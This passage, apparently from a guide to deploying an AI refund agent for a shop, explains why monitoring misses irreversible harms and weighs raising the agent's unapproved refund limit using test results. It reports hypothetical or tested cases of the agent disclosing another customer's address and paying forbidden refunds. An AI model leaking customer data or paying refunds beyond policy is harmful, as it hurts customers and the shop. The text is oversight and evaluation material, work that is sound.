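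Monitoring comes too late for harms that nobody can undo. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in a day, but it couldn't reverse a decision that someone had made on the model's advice. Suppose the refund agent gives out another customer's address in one of every 2,000 conversations. At 20,000 conversations a month, it would give out about 10 addresses. An audit of 1,000 conversations would miss all of them about 61% of the time, and even a successful audit would find an address only after the agent had disclosed it. For this risk, the shop has to rely on tests and hard limits before launch, and use monitoring to check that the limits still work.

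### A higher refund limit

In September, the shop's operations manager wants to let the agent pay up to $150 without asking staff, instead of $80. This means changing one number in a settings file. But the refund tool can't pay more than $150 per order, so the change would remove staff approval altogether.

The March tests give a first estimate. With only the file check on, the agent paid 25 of 200 forbidden requests, compared with 6 when staff approved the larger refunds. If the current agent behaves similarly and other requests are unaffected, the share of conversations that end in an improper refund would be

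0.04 × 12.5% + 0.96 × 0.5% = 0.98%

This is below the 1% pass mark, but so close to it that no affordable number of runs could establish the claim. About 800 customers a month ask for a forbidden refund, and the agent would pay about 100 of them instead of 24. If the 76 extra refunds average $115, they would cost about $8,700 a month. But the agent would probably also pay more customers what they are owed, because the safeguards caused some of its earlier underpayments.

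If the manager still wants to go ahead, the shop could proceed like this:

1. It updates the configuration record and the pass marks. The agent used to fail if it paid $120 without approval, but now it should pay when the policy allows it. The new rule is that it never pays more than $150 for one order, even in several payments.
2. The clerk writes new cases for refunds between $80 and $150, because staff used to make the final decision on these. She also writes new forgeries, since larger payments may attract more fraud.
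3. The engineers rerun the regression set. They can use a smaller sample of requests for other customers' data, because the order tool and its rules haven't changed.
4. The shop gives the new limit to 5% of customers for a month, and staff read every refund above $80 after the agent pays it. The shop decides beforehand how many mistakes will end the trial.

The shop might be able to get an answer more easily from its logs. Staff approval stopped 19 improper payments in March, and the shop can look up how large they were. If only 3 were for $100 or less, allowing refunds up to $100 without staff approval would bring the estimated rate to 0.66%, and staff would still decide the larger refunds.
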